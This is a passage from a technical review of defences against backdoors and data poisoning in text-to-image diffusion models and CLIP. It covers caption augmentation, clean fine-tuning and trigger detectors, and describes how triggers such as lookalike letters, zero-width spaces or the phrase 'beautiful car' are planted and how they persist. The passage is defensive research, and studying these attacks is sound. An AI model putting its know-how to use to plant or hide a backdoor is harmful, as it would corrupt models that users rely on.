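| Caption replacement | 0.565 | not tested |
| Word replacement or insertion | 0.638 | 0.524 |
| Word repetition | 0.614 | 0.576 |

Copying training images resembles a backdoor whose target is one fixed image, such as VillanDiffusion's. Somepalli and colleagues describe very specific captions as keys that retrieve particular pictures from the model's memory, and a trigger is a key that an attacker made deliberately. The recaptioning result is therefore encouraging for fixed-image targets. It is weaker evidence about a target such as "any Chow Chow", because a model can learn to draw Chow Chows from hundreds of different pictures without copying any of them.

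Replacing words in the training captions did not reduce copying, although doing the same to prompts did. When the training set contained duplicated pictures, word replacement during training raised the score from 0.576 to 0.645. A model trained on damaged captions may learn to retrieve the picture from damaged captions too, which would be another form of the side effect described above. But recaptioning also attaches many wordings to one picture, and it reduced copying the most. Varied, accurate captions may act differently from small variations on one caption, but the experiment was not designed to separate the two.

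Copying also increased when Somepalli and colleagues trained the text encoder along with the denoiser, so a developer with suspect data has a reason to leave the encoder frozen. *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) proposes making captions more general. That would probably remove a trigger that is a rare string or an incidental adjective, but not one that names the picture's subject.

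On the image side, *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) defends personalisation against poisoned pictures by combining JPEG compression, training only at the noisier steps and masking part of the loss. The poison is adversarial noise in the pictures, and no prompt contains a trigger. It is still an open question how much any of these operations lowers the ASR of a prompt trigger in a text-to-image model.

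### Augmentation in CLIP training

Tests on CLIP give more direct evidence on backdoors, but they cover only its encoders, and their triggers are patches or patterns in images. A successful attack makes CLIP classify any image containing the trigger as, for instance, a banana.

Bansal and colleagues added a second loss to CLIP's training that pulls each picture and each caption towards an altered copy of itself, so that the model learns about pictures and words separately. When they used this loss during training on poisoned data, the attack success rate stayed between 88% and 99% for three of four attacks. It fell to between 0.1% and 11.1% for all four when they instead applied the loss after training, while fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs. However, *Perturb and Recover* (2024) found that existing methods of cleaning CLIP failed against triggers with simple structured patterns.

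In *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) cropped, flipped, recoloured and blurred images and replaced, swapped or deleted words in captions while training on poisoned data. With 90 poisoned pairs among 100,000, these changes alone reduced the attack success rate from 42.3% to 0.33%.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is where the alterations were applied. In *CleanCLIP*, the loss that matches images with captions still received the original pairs, so $s$ was 1 for the link between trigger and target. Yang and colleagues altered both the image and the caption before matching them. The attack they tested was also weaker to begin with, and its patch was always in the top left corner, where a random crop can remove it. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each of these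 factors contributed.

Yang and colleagues' method, RoCLIP, combines augmentation with caption replacement. Every third pass through the data, it replaces each picture's caption with the most similar one from a changing pool. A poisoned picture of a deer with a caption about trucks will then usually receive a caption about something else. On a million image-caption pairs, the full method reduced the backdoor's ASR from 78% to 0%.

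The same researchers' later method, SafeCLIP, is meant to keep poisoned pairs out of the matching. It first trains the model on pictures and captions separately for five passes, then matches all pairs once at a very low learning rate. Pairs whose picture and caption are already similar form a safe set, which grows as training continues. The matching loss uses only the safe set, while the model continues to train on the remaining pictures and captions separately. Yang and colleagues report that the ASR of various backdoors fell from as much as 100% to 0%.

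Both methods separate images from mismatched captions, whereas synonym replacement only rewords the captions. A developer could use similar sorting to choose the training pairs for a generator. It should catch a Chow Chow captioned "beautiful car", but not a clean-label attack, in which the captions match the images. The reported percentages do not predict success against prompt triggers, because Stable Diffusion does not use CLIP's image encoder when it generates a picture from text.

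### Restoring pictures from their meaning

SemPurify, which Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, developed, cleans pictures more thoroughly than cropping or blurring. They designed it for pictures that users submit to a finished model, although a developer could run the same procedure on training images. It has three steps:

1. An image-tagging model extracts tags, such as "church" and "tower", and a more detailed set of embeddings.
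2. A simple transformation, such as blurring, damages any trigger pattern.
3. A text-to-image model restores the blurred picture, using the tags and embeddings as a guide to what it should contain.

The test on a generative model used EDSR, a network that increases image resolution and takes no prompt. A trigger in the input image made it produce the attacker's image. Yu and colleagues measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. SemPurify reduced the output's similarity to the attacker's image from 0.86 to 0.20. On clean inputs, similarity to the correct output fell from 0.89 to 0.78, so some detail was lost. An earlier method, DataElixir, reduced similarity to the attacker's image almost as much, to 0.21, but lowered the clean score to 0.61.

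These results show that regeneration can remove a trigger from a picture. In a text-to-image training set, it might also remove the faint noise that some clean-label attacks add to their images, but that would need testing. It would not help with the Chow Chow captioned "beautiful car", because the tagging model would tag it as a dog, the restoration would preserve the dog, and the caption would still be wrong. The tags would be more useful for checking captions, since a picture tagged "dog" and captioned "car" is an obvious one to remove.

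Regenerating a large collection would also take a lot of computation. SemPurify needs 0.51 seconds per picture on an A100 graphics processor, or about 85,000 processor-hours for 600 million pictures. For comparison, *Nightshade* cites 150,000 hours for training the first version of Stable Diffusion.

### The cost to prompt-following

Random word replacement removes ordinary words from captions as often as it removes triggers. To reduce $s$ to 0.05 for a lookalike-letter trigger, a developer would have to replace 95% of all words. Even at a replacement rate of 10%, a five-word caption such as "a dog on a bench" reaches the model unaltered only 59% of the time.

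Somepalli and colleagues found that their operations had little effect on FID and on a CLIP-based measure of how well images match prompts. Total randomisation did clear damage in a separate experiment on pictures from ten classes, where a model trained on captions of six random tokens had an FID of 39.8, compared with 17.74 for one trained on BLIP's captions. The model trained on random tokens also had no way to learn what any word meant, which FID does not measure.

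RoCLIP's results show that a defence can look harmless when a test leaves out language. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, a classifier trained on the defended model's image features was slightly more accurate than one trained on ordinary CLIP's (24.1% against 22.2%). But when the model had to match pictures with written class names, which is closer to what a text-to-image model needs, accuracy fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, and it was lower on seven of the ten datasets tested.

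Recaptioning does less harm because the new captions are mostly true. It loses details that the captioning model cannot detect or recognise, such as the name of a person, a place or an artist. This defeats the purpose of training a personalisation file. If a user trains on five pictures of "sks dog", the captioner will write "a brown dog", and the identifier, like a trigger, will survive in only one draw out of 21. With so few pictures, the user can check the captions by hand instead.

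## Fine-tuning on a small clean dataset

Purification fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor in a finished model, whereas randomising the data helps only during the original training. It requires no knowledge of the trigger, and if it works, the model no longer needs a prompt filter.

### The procedure

A defender has to make the following choices:

1. **Data.** The image–caption pairs should come from a source that the attacker could not reach. Published tests have used sets of 10,000 or 30,000 captioned photographs, or pairs from a large web collection.
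2. **Component.** The defender trains the denoiser, the text encoder or both, and freezes the rest.
3. **Full fine-tuning or an adapter.** Full fine-tuning updates every weight of the chosen component. An adapter leaves them frozen and trains a small addition.
4. **Length and learning rate.** Runs last from a few hundred to about 10,000 steps. Common learning rates are about $10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning and $10^{-4}$ for adapters.

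The loss, $L_{\text{clean}}$, is the same denoising loss as in the original training, averaged over a batch of clean pairs. After each batch, the program moves the weights a small distance against the gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the defender trains the text encoder, $\theta$ stands for the encoder's weights, and the gradient passes through the frozen denoiser.

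An adapter such as LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + A_1A_2$, and only the thin matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$ are trained. For a matrix of 768 by 1,280 entries, a rank-4 adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 983,040. This saves memory but limits how far the model can move from its backdoored state. The original weights still contain the backdoor, so it may come back if a user unloads the adapter.

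Fine-tuning time depends mostly on which component is trained. *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports 859 million parameters in Stable Diffusion's denoiser and 123 million in its text encoder. On an A40 graphics card, one pass over 20,000 samples took 7.5 hours for an attack on the denoiser and 3.2 hours for one on the text encoder. Purifying either component should take about as long as attacking it, since both use the same kind of training.

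A defender who does not know the trigger has to guess how many steps to fine-tune for, because they cannot measure the attack success rate and the loss on clean data is already low at the start.

### Why clean pairs may leave the trigger intact

Let $L_{\text{trig}}$ be the loss on triggered prompts paired with the pictures the user actually wanted. It is high in a backdoored model, and purification has to lower it. One step on clean data changes it by approximately

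$$\Delta L_{\text{trig}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{trig}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{clean}} = -\eta\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{trig}}\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{clean}}\rVert\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The step achieves little if the clean gradient is small, or if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular because the prompts depend on different features.

A backdoored model that still matches the clean model on ordinary prompts has little left to learn from clean pairs, so attackers who hide the backdoor also make the average gradient on clean data small. Single-batch gradients are still nonzero because no denoiser can predict random noise exactly, but they point in different directions and largely cancel out. The weights therefore drift slowly and randomly, which may eventually disturb the backdoor but is not directed towards removing it.

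A model with a single layer shows both effects in numbers. Let the row vector $u$ stand for a clean prompt and $u_t$ for a triggered one, both of length 1. The layer multiplies them by a matrix $W$. For the clean prompt it should produce $v$, so its error is $e = uW - v$, and the loss is $\lVert e\rVert_2^2$. One step on the clean prompt changes the output for the triggered prompt by

$$u_t\,\Delta W = -2\eta\,(u_t u^{\top})\,e$$

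Each fine-tuning step on a clean prompt moves the triggered output by the remaining clean error times the overlap between the clean and triggered prompts, times twice the learning rate $\eta$. Suppose the overlap is 0.3, $\eta$ is 0.1, the clean error is 0.01 and the triggered error is 1. The first step moves the triggered output by 0.0006. Each step also shrinks the clean error by a fifth, so even unlimited steps move the triggered output by only $0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.003$ in total. If the clean data instead contain the triggered prompt itself, with the right picture, the overlap and the error are both 1. Each step then removes a fifth of the error, leaving 11% after ten steps.

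A real denoiser has many layers and sees thousands of different prompts, so these numbers are only an analogy, but some measurements fit it well. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested 17 backdoored language models and found that one epoch of clean fine-tuning left the average ASR at 99%. Perplexity went from 25.31 to 25.36, so the training had hardly changed the models.

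Clean pairs without the trigger evidently also did little to counteract an attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model for 100,000 steps on a web collection in which 1% of the pairs were poisoned, and the attack still reached an ASR of 86%.

The argument weakens when the clean dataset differs greatly from the model's training data, as a set of technical drawings might. The model's error on the clean data is then large, which produces large gradients. These may change the weights enough to break the backdoor, along with other capabilities.

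### The persistence test of BadT2I

Zhai and colleagues tested purification on their landscape-patch backdoor, whose trigger is a zero-width space at the start of the prompt. They planted the backdoor with 4,000 training steps, then fine-tuned the model on LAION-Aesthetics, the web collection they had also used for the attack. They do not say which component they fine-tuned, but the rest of their work trains only the denoiser. To measure the backdoor, they computed the mean squared error between the corner of each triggered image and the attacker's patch, so a low error means the patch is still there.

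They compared three ways of fine-tuning:

- **Ordinary captions.** After 10,000 steps the error was still only 0.068, which they considered low. The backdoor had survived.
- **Captions with the trigger at a random position.** They inserted the zero-width space with a probability of 0.2 or 0.5, and kept the correct picture. The error rose gradually, so the backdoor weakened but did not vanish at once.
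- **Captions with the trigger at the beginning.** This was its position during the attack. The error rose quickly to the level of a clean model and stayed there.

If the batch size was 16, as in the attack, 10,000 steps cover 160,000 pairs. That is a long run for a user who wanted a quick repair, and too little training is unlikely to explain the failure.

The position of the trigger probably matters because CLIP's text encoder computes each token's vector from only that token and the ones before it. A trigger at the beginning can shift the vectors of the whole prompt, while a trigger in the middle shifts only its own and those that follow. In terms of the one-layer model, a randomly placed trigger overlaps less with the prompts that activate the backdoor, so each correction has less effect.

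In *Sealing The Backdoor*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025) tried a similar correction on Stable Diffusion 1.4, training on triggered prompts paired with the original, unaltered images. Human judges reviewed the results for 100 prompts and found that the training had removed a BadT2I patch from 97% of the images and a black-and-white style from 81%. They consider the method impractical because defenders seldom have the original images. That objection seems too strong, since any correctly captioned image should work once the trigger is added to its caption, though the defender must also know the trigger, which is harder.

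### Fine-tuning the text encoder

Zhang and colleagues ran a shorter test on five attacks. They fine-tuned the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 30,000 COCO captions with a batch size of 16 and measured the ASR during fine-tuning. Each figure is an average over four backdoored models, with 100 prompts per model.

| Attack | 0 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 97.25% | 96.25% | 94.5% | 93.75% |
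| VillanDiffusion | 99.5% | 98.5% | 96% | 71.25% |
| EvilEdit | 75.75% | 65.75% | 34.75% | 12.25% |
| BadT2I | 65.5% | 64% | 12% | 12% |
| Structural trigger | 97.5% | 96.25% | 89.5% | 85.5% |

Zhang and colleagues trained the text encoder and kept the denoiser frozen. The backdoors in the text encoder (Rickrolling and the structural attack) survived best, while those in the denoiser (EvilEdit and BadT2I) nearly disappeared, which at first seems the reverse of what one would expect.

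A likely explanation is that the fine-tuned encoder no longer produced the embeddings that the backdoored denoiser responded to. EvilEdit, for instance, adjusts the cross-attention weights to fit the embedding of one trigger. If fine-tuning the encoder changes that embedding, the adjusted weights no longer match it. This would disable the backdoor but leave it in the denoiser, so restoring the original encoder would reactivate it.

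Rickrolling's triggers are characters that English captions do not contain, so its backdoor may have survived because clean captions have too little in common with them. Small clean gradients can hardly be the whole reason, because this backdoored model produced much worse ordinary images than the clean model (FID 72.05, against 19.08), which left plenty for the training to correct.

Zhang and colleagues do not report the learning rate or the loss used for fine-tuning, and 500 steps at $10^{-4}$ can move the weights roughly ten times as far as 500 steps at $10^{-5}$. They also do not report image quality after fine-tuning. If the encoder and the denoiser no longer matched, results on ordinary prompts may have suffered too, and a model that follows prompts badly will also produce fewer targets. The share of a clean model's images that their judge would count as targets is also missing. BadT2I's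 score of 12% at both 100 and 500 steps looks like this baseline rate, in which case the backdoor had stopped working completely. VillanDiffusion's score was still falling when the test ended.

### Why the two tests disagree about BadT2I

The two studies tested rather different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though a backdoor survived 10,000 steps in one and vanished within 100 in the other.

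| | Zhai and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Component fine-tuned | denoiser, it seems | text encoder |
| Backdoor | patch in the corner | replaced object |
| Clean data | LAION-Aesthetics, as in the attack | COCO captions |
| Measure | squared error of the patch | ASR |
| Longest run | 10,000 steps | 500 steps |

The choice of which component to fine-tune probably matters most. Fine-tuning the text encoder changes the trigger's embedding, whereas fine-tuning only the denoiser leaves that embedding as it was during the attack, so the backdoor still receives the input it was trained to respond to.

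The type of backdoor also affects how well fine-tuning removes it. Before fine-tuning, Zhai and colleagues' patch appeared in 97.8% of triggered images, while the object backdoor in the other test had a success rate of 65.5%. The weaker backdoor is presumably easier to remove. A patch also looks the same in every image, whereas turning a dog into a cat depends on the embedding of the word "dog", which captions of dogs can shift during fine-tuning.

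Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned on the same dataset they had used for the attack's training pairs. They had trained the model to imitate the clean denoiser on captions like these, so the clean gradients should have been especially small. COCO's captions are plainer and more uniform, and may have changed the encoder more.

The measures cannot be converted into each other. An average error of 0.068 could mean that the patch had faded a little in every image, or that it was missing from some images and perfect in the rest. An ASR would distinguish these cases. Neither study therefore refutes the other, and a result for one component is weak evidence about another. Fine-tuning the denoiser on COCO with the object backdoor, and measuring both ASR and ordinary quality, would settle most of the disagreement.

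### Tests from 2026

The semantic backdoor of Chen and colleagues, whose trigger is a whole scene, kept an ASR above 90% after either full or LoRA fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on clean data. The attack fits the cross-attention weights to eleven phrasings of the scene, whereas EvilEdit fits them to a single trigger. Covering a wider range of phrasings should help the backdoor tolerate small shifts that would break EvilEdit. The comparison is loose, though, because EvilEdit was tested with a changed text encoder.

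*Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA as defences against an attack that plants many backdoors at once, each with a rare-word trigger. The attack success rate fell gradually with both methods, but LoRA weakened the backdoors less, as one would expect given its more constrained weight updates. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed fairly stable.

Wang and colleagues also applied five other attacks to the same model after their own. As scored by human judges, the ASR of their original attack fell only from 98.8% to 89.2%. The later attacks altered the model more aggressively than a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on clean photographs would, so it is not surprising that such fine-tuning often lowers the ASR less.

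Braun and colleagues studied concept erasure, in which a developer fine-tunes or edits a model so that it can no longer draw a given concept, such as birds. They linked a random string to the concept before erasing it, then checked whether the string still produced birds. Their judge would pick the right class 10% of the time by chance. The table gives the ASR for three of the six erasure methods they tested.

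| Erasure method | Part it changes | Backdoor in text encoder | Backdoor in cross-attention | Backdoor across the denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | cross-attention | 9.8% | 92.0% | 94.2% |
| ESD | denoiser | 8.5% | 38.0% | 70.8% |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 82.8% | 44.1% | 61.6% |

The figures average several object classes. Here too, a backdoor in the text encoder survived changes to the text encoder but not changes to later parts of the model. UCE redirects the embedding of "bird", so a trigger that produces the same embedding is redirected too. AdvUnlearn changes how the encoder processes the word "bird" and can miss the separate route from the trigger. These are not purification results, because concept erasure uses the name of the target and purification does not. But they make it risky to assume that training the infected component is enough.

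The backdoors that Braun and colleagues spread across the whole denoiser were generally the hardest to remove, including in FLUX. After ESD had erased nudity from FLUX, this deep backdoor still raised the number of exposed body parts from 275 to 761 in images generated from 931 test prompts.

### When the trigger is an ordinary phrase

Clean English captions may well contain "beautiful car", but they will almost never contain a Cyrillic "o" inside "dog" or the string "mignneko". Fine-tuning on a photograph of a car captioned "beautiful car" directly counters the backdoored model's association of that phrase with a Chow Chow. Purification therefore has an advantage over prompt filters when the trigger consists of ordinary words.

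The difficulty is that exact phrases are rare. Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 captions mention a car, and that one in 200 of these says "beautiful car". The probability per caption is then $p = 0.0001$, and in a dataset of $n = 10{,}000$ captions the expected count and the chance of finding none are

$$np = 1, \qquad (1-p)^n \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

So more than a third of such datasets would contain no correction. A defender would need about 30,000 captions for a 95% chance of including at least one correction. A run of 500 steps with a batch size of 16 covers 8,000 captions and would include the phrase 0.8 times on average.

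Even in 10,000 steps, or 16 passes through the dataset, a single such caption would appear only 16 times. Zhai and colleagues inserted their trigger into at least a fifth of the captions, which would give at least 32,000 corrections over the same number of steps, or at least 2,000 times as many. They tried no insertion probability between 0 and 0.2, so the smallest number of corrections that would have been enough is unknown.

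The other 199 captions about cars help little, because the backdoored model already draws a car correctly for "a red car" or "a car by the sea" and so has hardly any error to learn from. Captions about beautiful beaches have the same problem. A defender could write captions for many common pairs of words, but 100 adjectives and 500 nouns make 50,000 pairs, each of which needs a suitable picture.

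For the Textual Inversion version of the "beautiful car" backdoor, a correct caption could even do harm, because the phrase's own embedding lies close to that of "chow chow". If the defender trains only the denoiser, it learns to draw a car from an embedding that means a dog, which might make its images of Chow Chows worse. Deleting the phrase's added embedding is simpler and safer.

A trigger that is a single common word should be easier to correct. If a poisoned model draws cats for "dog", and 200 of the 10,000 clean captions mention dogs, a 500-step run shows the model about 160 correct examples. The structural trigger in Zhang and colleagues' test also consists entirely of ordinary words, but they chose sentence patterns that seldom occur in real prompts. Its ASR was still 85.5% after 500 steps.

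Zhang and colleagues' average of 71.25% for VillanDiffusion might combine different results for different kinds of trigger. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) used six triggers for this attack, including the ordinary words "coffee" and "latte" as well as "mignneko". If the four models behind the average had a similar mixture, it could come from three backdoors at 95% and one at zero. Zhang and colleagues do not report results by trigger, so it is unclear whether backdoors triggered by ordinary words wore off faster.

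*You Are the Trigger* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, a speech recognition attack in which the trigger is one person's voice. Clean fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success rate in the speech model Whisper to 0%, whether or not the recordings included that person. In a second model, Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuning on recordings from another dataset lowered it only from 46.5% to 32.5% on average. The Whisper result shows that clean data does not always need to contain the trigger. But voices have a lot in common, so clean and triggered inputs may overlap more than they do when the trigger is an odd character in a prompt.

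Planted biases are harder to correct, because the fine-tuning images have to contradict the bias as well as match their captions. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) made chosen attributes four to eight times as common in images that still fitted the prompt. *AutoDebias* (2025) gives "president" together with "writing" as an example of a trigger for this kind of bias. It cites earlier work as finding that the bias persisted after further training on a large clean dataset, but gives no rates.

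Suppose a backdoor makes every doctor in a hospital scene male, and 80% of the doctors in the clean photographs are also men. Most of these photographs are consistent with the backdoor, and fine-tuning on them would at best reduce the share of male doctors to 80%. The dataset needs the right balance of pictures as well as correct captions.

### Damage to ordinary pictures

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can make the model overfit to peculiarities of the data, such as a photographic style or a narrow range of subjects. More steps and a higher learning rate make purification more likely to break the backdoor, but they also make this overfitting worse.

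In Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues' test, removing the black-and-white backdoor lowered an automatic image-quality score from 0.70 to 0.64, while removing the patch backdoor raised it slightly, from 0.65 to 0.67. The correction does not always reduce quality, though a single average may be too coarse to show its effect.

The 100,000-step run by Braun and colleagues is a clearer example of forgetting. A classifier recognised celebrities in 91.6% of the pictures meant to show them before the run and in 77.0% afterwards, even though the FID improved from 39.78 to 37.79. Braun and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few pictures of people. The run was much longer than a typical purification and its data contained 1% poison, but this kind of forgetting can also happen with entirely clean data.

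A backdoor can survive heavy pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero. When Chen and colleagues pruned 30% of the weights, the ASR of their semantic backdoor was still 97%. They had to prune half of the weights before it fell to zero, and by then the FID had doubled from 23.83 to 47.53.

### Backdoors that come back

Further training can activate a backdoor as well as weaken one. *All-in-One* (2026) describes an attack on language models that stays dormant until a user transforms the model in certain ways. Fine-tuning was not one of the intended transformations, but it could still activate the attack. On WikiText, a collection of encyclopaedia articles, the ASR of a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B reached 93% within 100 steps and was still high after 1,500. On CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises, it never rose above 14% in the reported steps and then fell to zero. Both datasets were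 harmless, and a user could not have known from the data which one was safe to train on.

Image generators may behave differently, and comparable tests on them are still lacking. However, Braun and colleagues tracked their backdoors throughout concept erasure. They found that stopping early could make the most persistent one look weaker than it was, and that some erased concepts returned. A low ASR immediately after purification is therefore weaker evidence than one that stays low after further training, which users of open models often do to add a new style or a personal subject such as a pet.

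## Locating the trigger and removing it

Fine-tuning weakened BadT2I much faster when the training captions contained the trigger, so it helps to look for the trigger first. Testing every candidate is impractical because CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens allows more than two billion two-token sequences alone. Most published methods instead detect triggered prompts when users enter them, based on the model's internal activity or the generated image.

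### Attention maps that look alike

*T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first such detector for text-to-image diffusion models. It uses the model's cross-attention maps, which normally differ from word to word. When a prompt contains a Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion trigger, the maps for all the words have nearly the same layout, because the trigger has to suppress the other words to produce its own image.

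The simpler version of T2IShield averages each token's map over 50 denoising steps and measures how much the maps differ from one another:

$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M_i - \bar M\rVert_F$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens, $M_i$ is the averaged map of token $i$, and $\bar M$ is the mean of the maps. A small $D$ means the maps are alike, and T2IShield flags the prompt if $D$ is below 2.5. A second version reduces each map to 20 numbers, computes their covariance matrix and passes it to a linear classifier. Wang and colleagues trained this classifier on 3,000 triggered and 3,000 harmless prompts.

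They tested both versions on triggers and targets absent from the training set. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger, and recall is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Trigger | Attack | F1, simple version | F1, covariance version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unusual letters (average) | Rickrolling | 95.0% | 90.8% |
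| "mignneko" | VillanDiffusion | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| "[trigger]" | VillanDiffusion | 79.7% | 88.9% |
| "kitty" | VillanDiffusion | 83.7% | 93.3% |
| "anonymous" | VillanDiffusion | 73.3% | 77.9% |

Symbols seem easier to detect than words, but the attack may explain the difference, because every symbol here came from Rickrolling and every word from VillanDiffusion. Within VillanDiffusion, the two ordinary words were the easiest and the hardest to detect, with the rare string in between. This makes sense because the method ignores how common a word is, which is an advantage over spelling checks and ONION.

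### Images that stay alike

UFID, which Guan and colleagues published in 2024, does not need the model's weights. It adds random phrases to the prompt, generates a picture for each version and compares the pictures. Adding "in the snow" to a harmless prompt changes the picture, but if the prompt contains a VillanDiffusion trigger, the model keeps generating the same picture of a cat. According to *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, UFID links every pair of pictures, weights each link by similarity, and flags the prompt if the resulting network is dense.

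UFID and T2IShield both assume that the trigger determines the whole image. Zhai, Li and colleagues compared them with their own detector, NaviT2I, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. The T2IShield column shows results for the covariance version.

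| Trigger | What the backdoor changes | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike "o" | whole picture | 94.1% | 72.9% | 99.9% |
| Zero-width space | patch | 62.1% | 47.6% | 97.0% |
| "mignneko" | whole picture | 98.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| "kitty" | whole picture | 92.6% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| "I like this photo." | patch | 70.7% | 62.4% | 89.7% |
| "* car" | one object | 68.5% | 64.0% | 99.8% |
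| "beautiful cat" | one object | 57.8% | 42.7% | 85.5% |

How well T2IShield and UFID detect a backdoor depends more on how much it changes the image than on the kind of trigger. Both detect the ordinary word "kitty" well but do poorly on the zero-width space, which a simple character filter would remove. When a backdoor only adds a patch or swaps one animal for another, the rest of the image still follows the prompt. Phrases added to the prompt then change the image as usual, so UFID does not flag it.

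Xu, Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*. T2IShield's F1 score was 36.0% on EvilEdit and 20.4% on a personalisation attack, and UFID's scores were 5.9% and 11.1%. They examined the attention maps to explain it. Under both attacks, each word kept its own map, much as in a clean model. The only visible difference was that the map for "beautiful cat" corresponded to a zebra or a backpack.

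### One word with too much influence

NaviT2I looks for a single word that affects the denoiser far more than its meaning would justify. It replaces each word in turn with a padding token, leaving out function words such as "the", and runs the denoiser for one step. For word $i$, it then computes

$$V_i = \frac{\delta(x,x_i)}{\lVert E(x)-E(x_i)\rVert_2}$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt without word $i$ and $\delta$ adds up the average changes in neuron activity across the denoiser's layers. Dividing by the change in the embedding allows for the fact that removing an important word such as "dog" always has a large effect. The prompt's score is the largest $V_i$ divided by the mean of the values below the 75th percentile. If six words have values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, the last two drop out of the mean, which is then 1.0, and the score is 4.

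One step is enough for many attacks because the first steps largely determine what the picture contains. When Zhai and colleagues switched between a triggered and a clean prompt during a single generation, the picture followed whichever prompt came first, even when the other prompt controlled more of the 50 steps. NaviT2I therefore needs about seven passes through the denoiser for a typical caption. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, it took 1.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.5 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID.

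Masking single words can also reveal a trigger phrase, since removing either word of "beautiful cat" breaks the trigger. But NaviT2I did worst on this trigger, with 71.7% accuracy on a test where guessing gives 50%, compared with 91.2% for the lookalike "o".

Checking only the first step can also miss a backdoor. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested NaviT2I on the DreamBooth type of personalisation attack, and it was only 52.7% accurate. They found that this backdoor barely disturbed the early steps and became visible only in the middle of the process or later.

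Xu and colleagues' own detector, GrainPS, uses word pairs, so it is better suited to triggers such as "beautiful cat". It pairs every word in the prompt with every object word, then compares the cross-attention keys and values for each pair with those for the object word alone. In a clean model, "beautiful cat" and "cat" give similar keys and values, but in the backdoored model, adding "beautiful" shifts them towards the target.

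Some harmless words also change an object a great deal, as when "store" becomes "motorcycle store". GrainPS allows for this by subtracting the similarity that BERT, an ordinary language model, assigns to the same two expressions. It achieved an F1 score of 86.9% on EvilEdit and 88.4% on the personalisation attack, compared with 96.7% on Rickrolling. In the ablation test, removing the BERT correction lowered the EvilEdit score by about four points.

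### Comparing the picture with the request

*BlackMirror* checks the finished picture against the prompt, so it also works on a hosted model whose weights nobody outside can inspect. It has two stages:

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture several times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists. Objects that are in only one of the two sources, prompt or picture, become suspects.
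2. BlackMirror removes correctly drawn objects from the prompt at random and generates new pictures. It then asks the vision-language model whether each suspect is still present or still missing.

In the Chow Chow example, the prompt "a beautiful car beside a tree" would produce a dog and a tree. The dog and the missing car are suspicious because they don't match the prompt. BlackMirror can drop the tree from the prompt, but it keeps "beautiful car", so the dog still appears. An object that the model added by chance would usually disappear.

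For an unexpected object $o$, the score over $N$ new pictures is

$$s(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j(o)$$

where $p_j(o)$ is the probability that the vision-language model gives to the answer "yes" for picture $j$. For a missing object, BlackMirror uses $1-p_j(o)$ instead. It flags the prompt if any suspect scores above 0.999, normally with $N=5$. Parallel checks cover patches and styles.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, BlackMirror detected 95.4% of triggered prompts on average, with rates of 85.7% for EvilEdit and 96% for the BadT2I patch. It needs its second stage, because without it the false-positive rate (the share of harmless prompts flagged) was 93.1%. With the second stage, the rate was still 15.1%. *BlackMirror* reports a rate below 5% in its text for attacks that replace objects, but its results table gives 14.3% for BadT2I and 10.3% for EvilEdit.

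The paper does not separate results by kind of trigger. In principle, an ordinary phrase should be no harder to find than a symbol, since the check depends on the picture. But if a planted bias makes every doctor a man, the check has no missing or unexpected object to report, because the picture still contains the doctor the user asked for.

### Learning what normal generation looks like

All of these methods look for a particular symptom. Li and colleagues proposed a detector in September 2026 that learns how a picture normally develops and flags departures from that. At every denoising step $k$, it summarises the cross-attention maps, the latent and the predicted noise in a vector $r_k$. The summary includes, for instance, how widely attention spreads over the words and how much the latent has changed since the previous step. A small network $g$, trained only on harmless prompts, predicts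 the next change. With $k$ counting the steps in the order of generation, the error is

$$e_k = \frac{1}{d_r}\lVert r_{k+1} - r_k - g(r_k,k)\rVert_2^2$$

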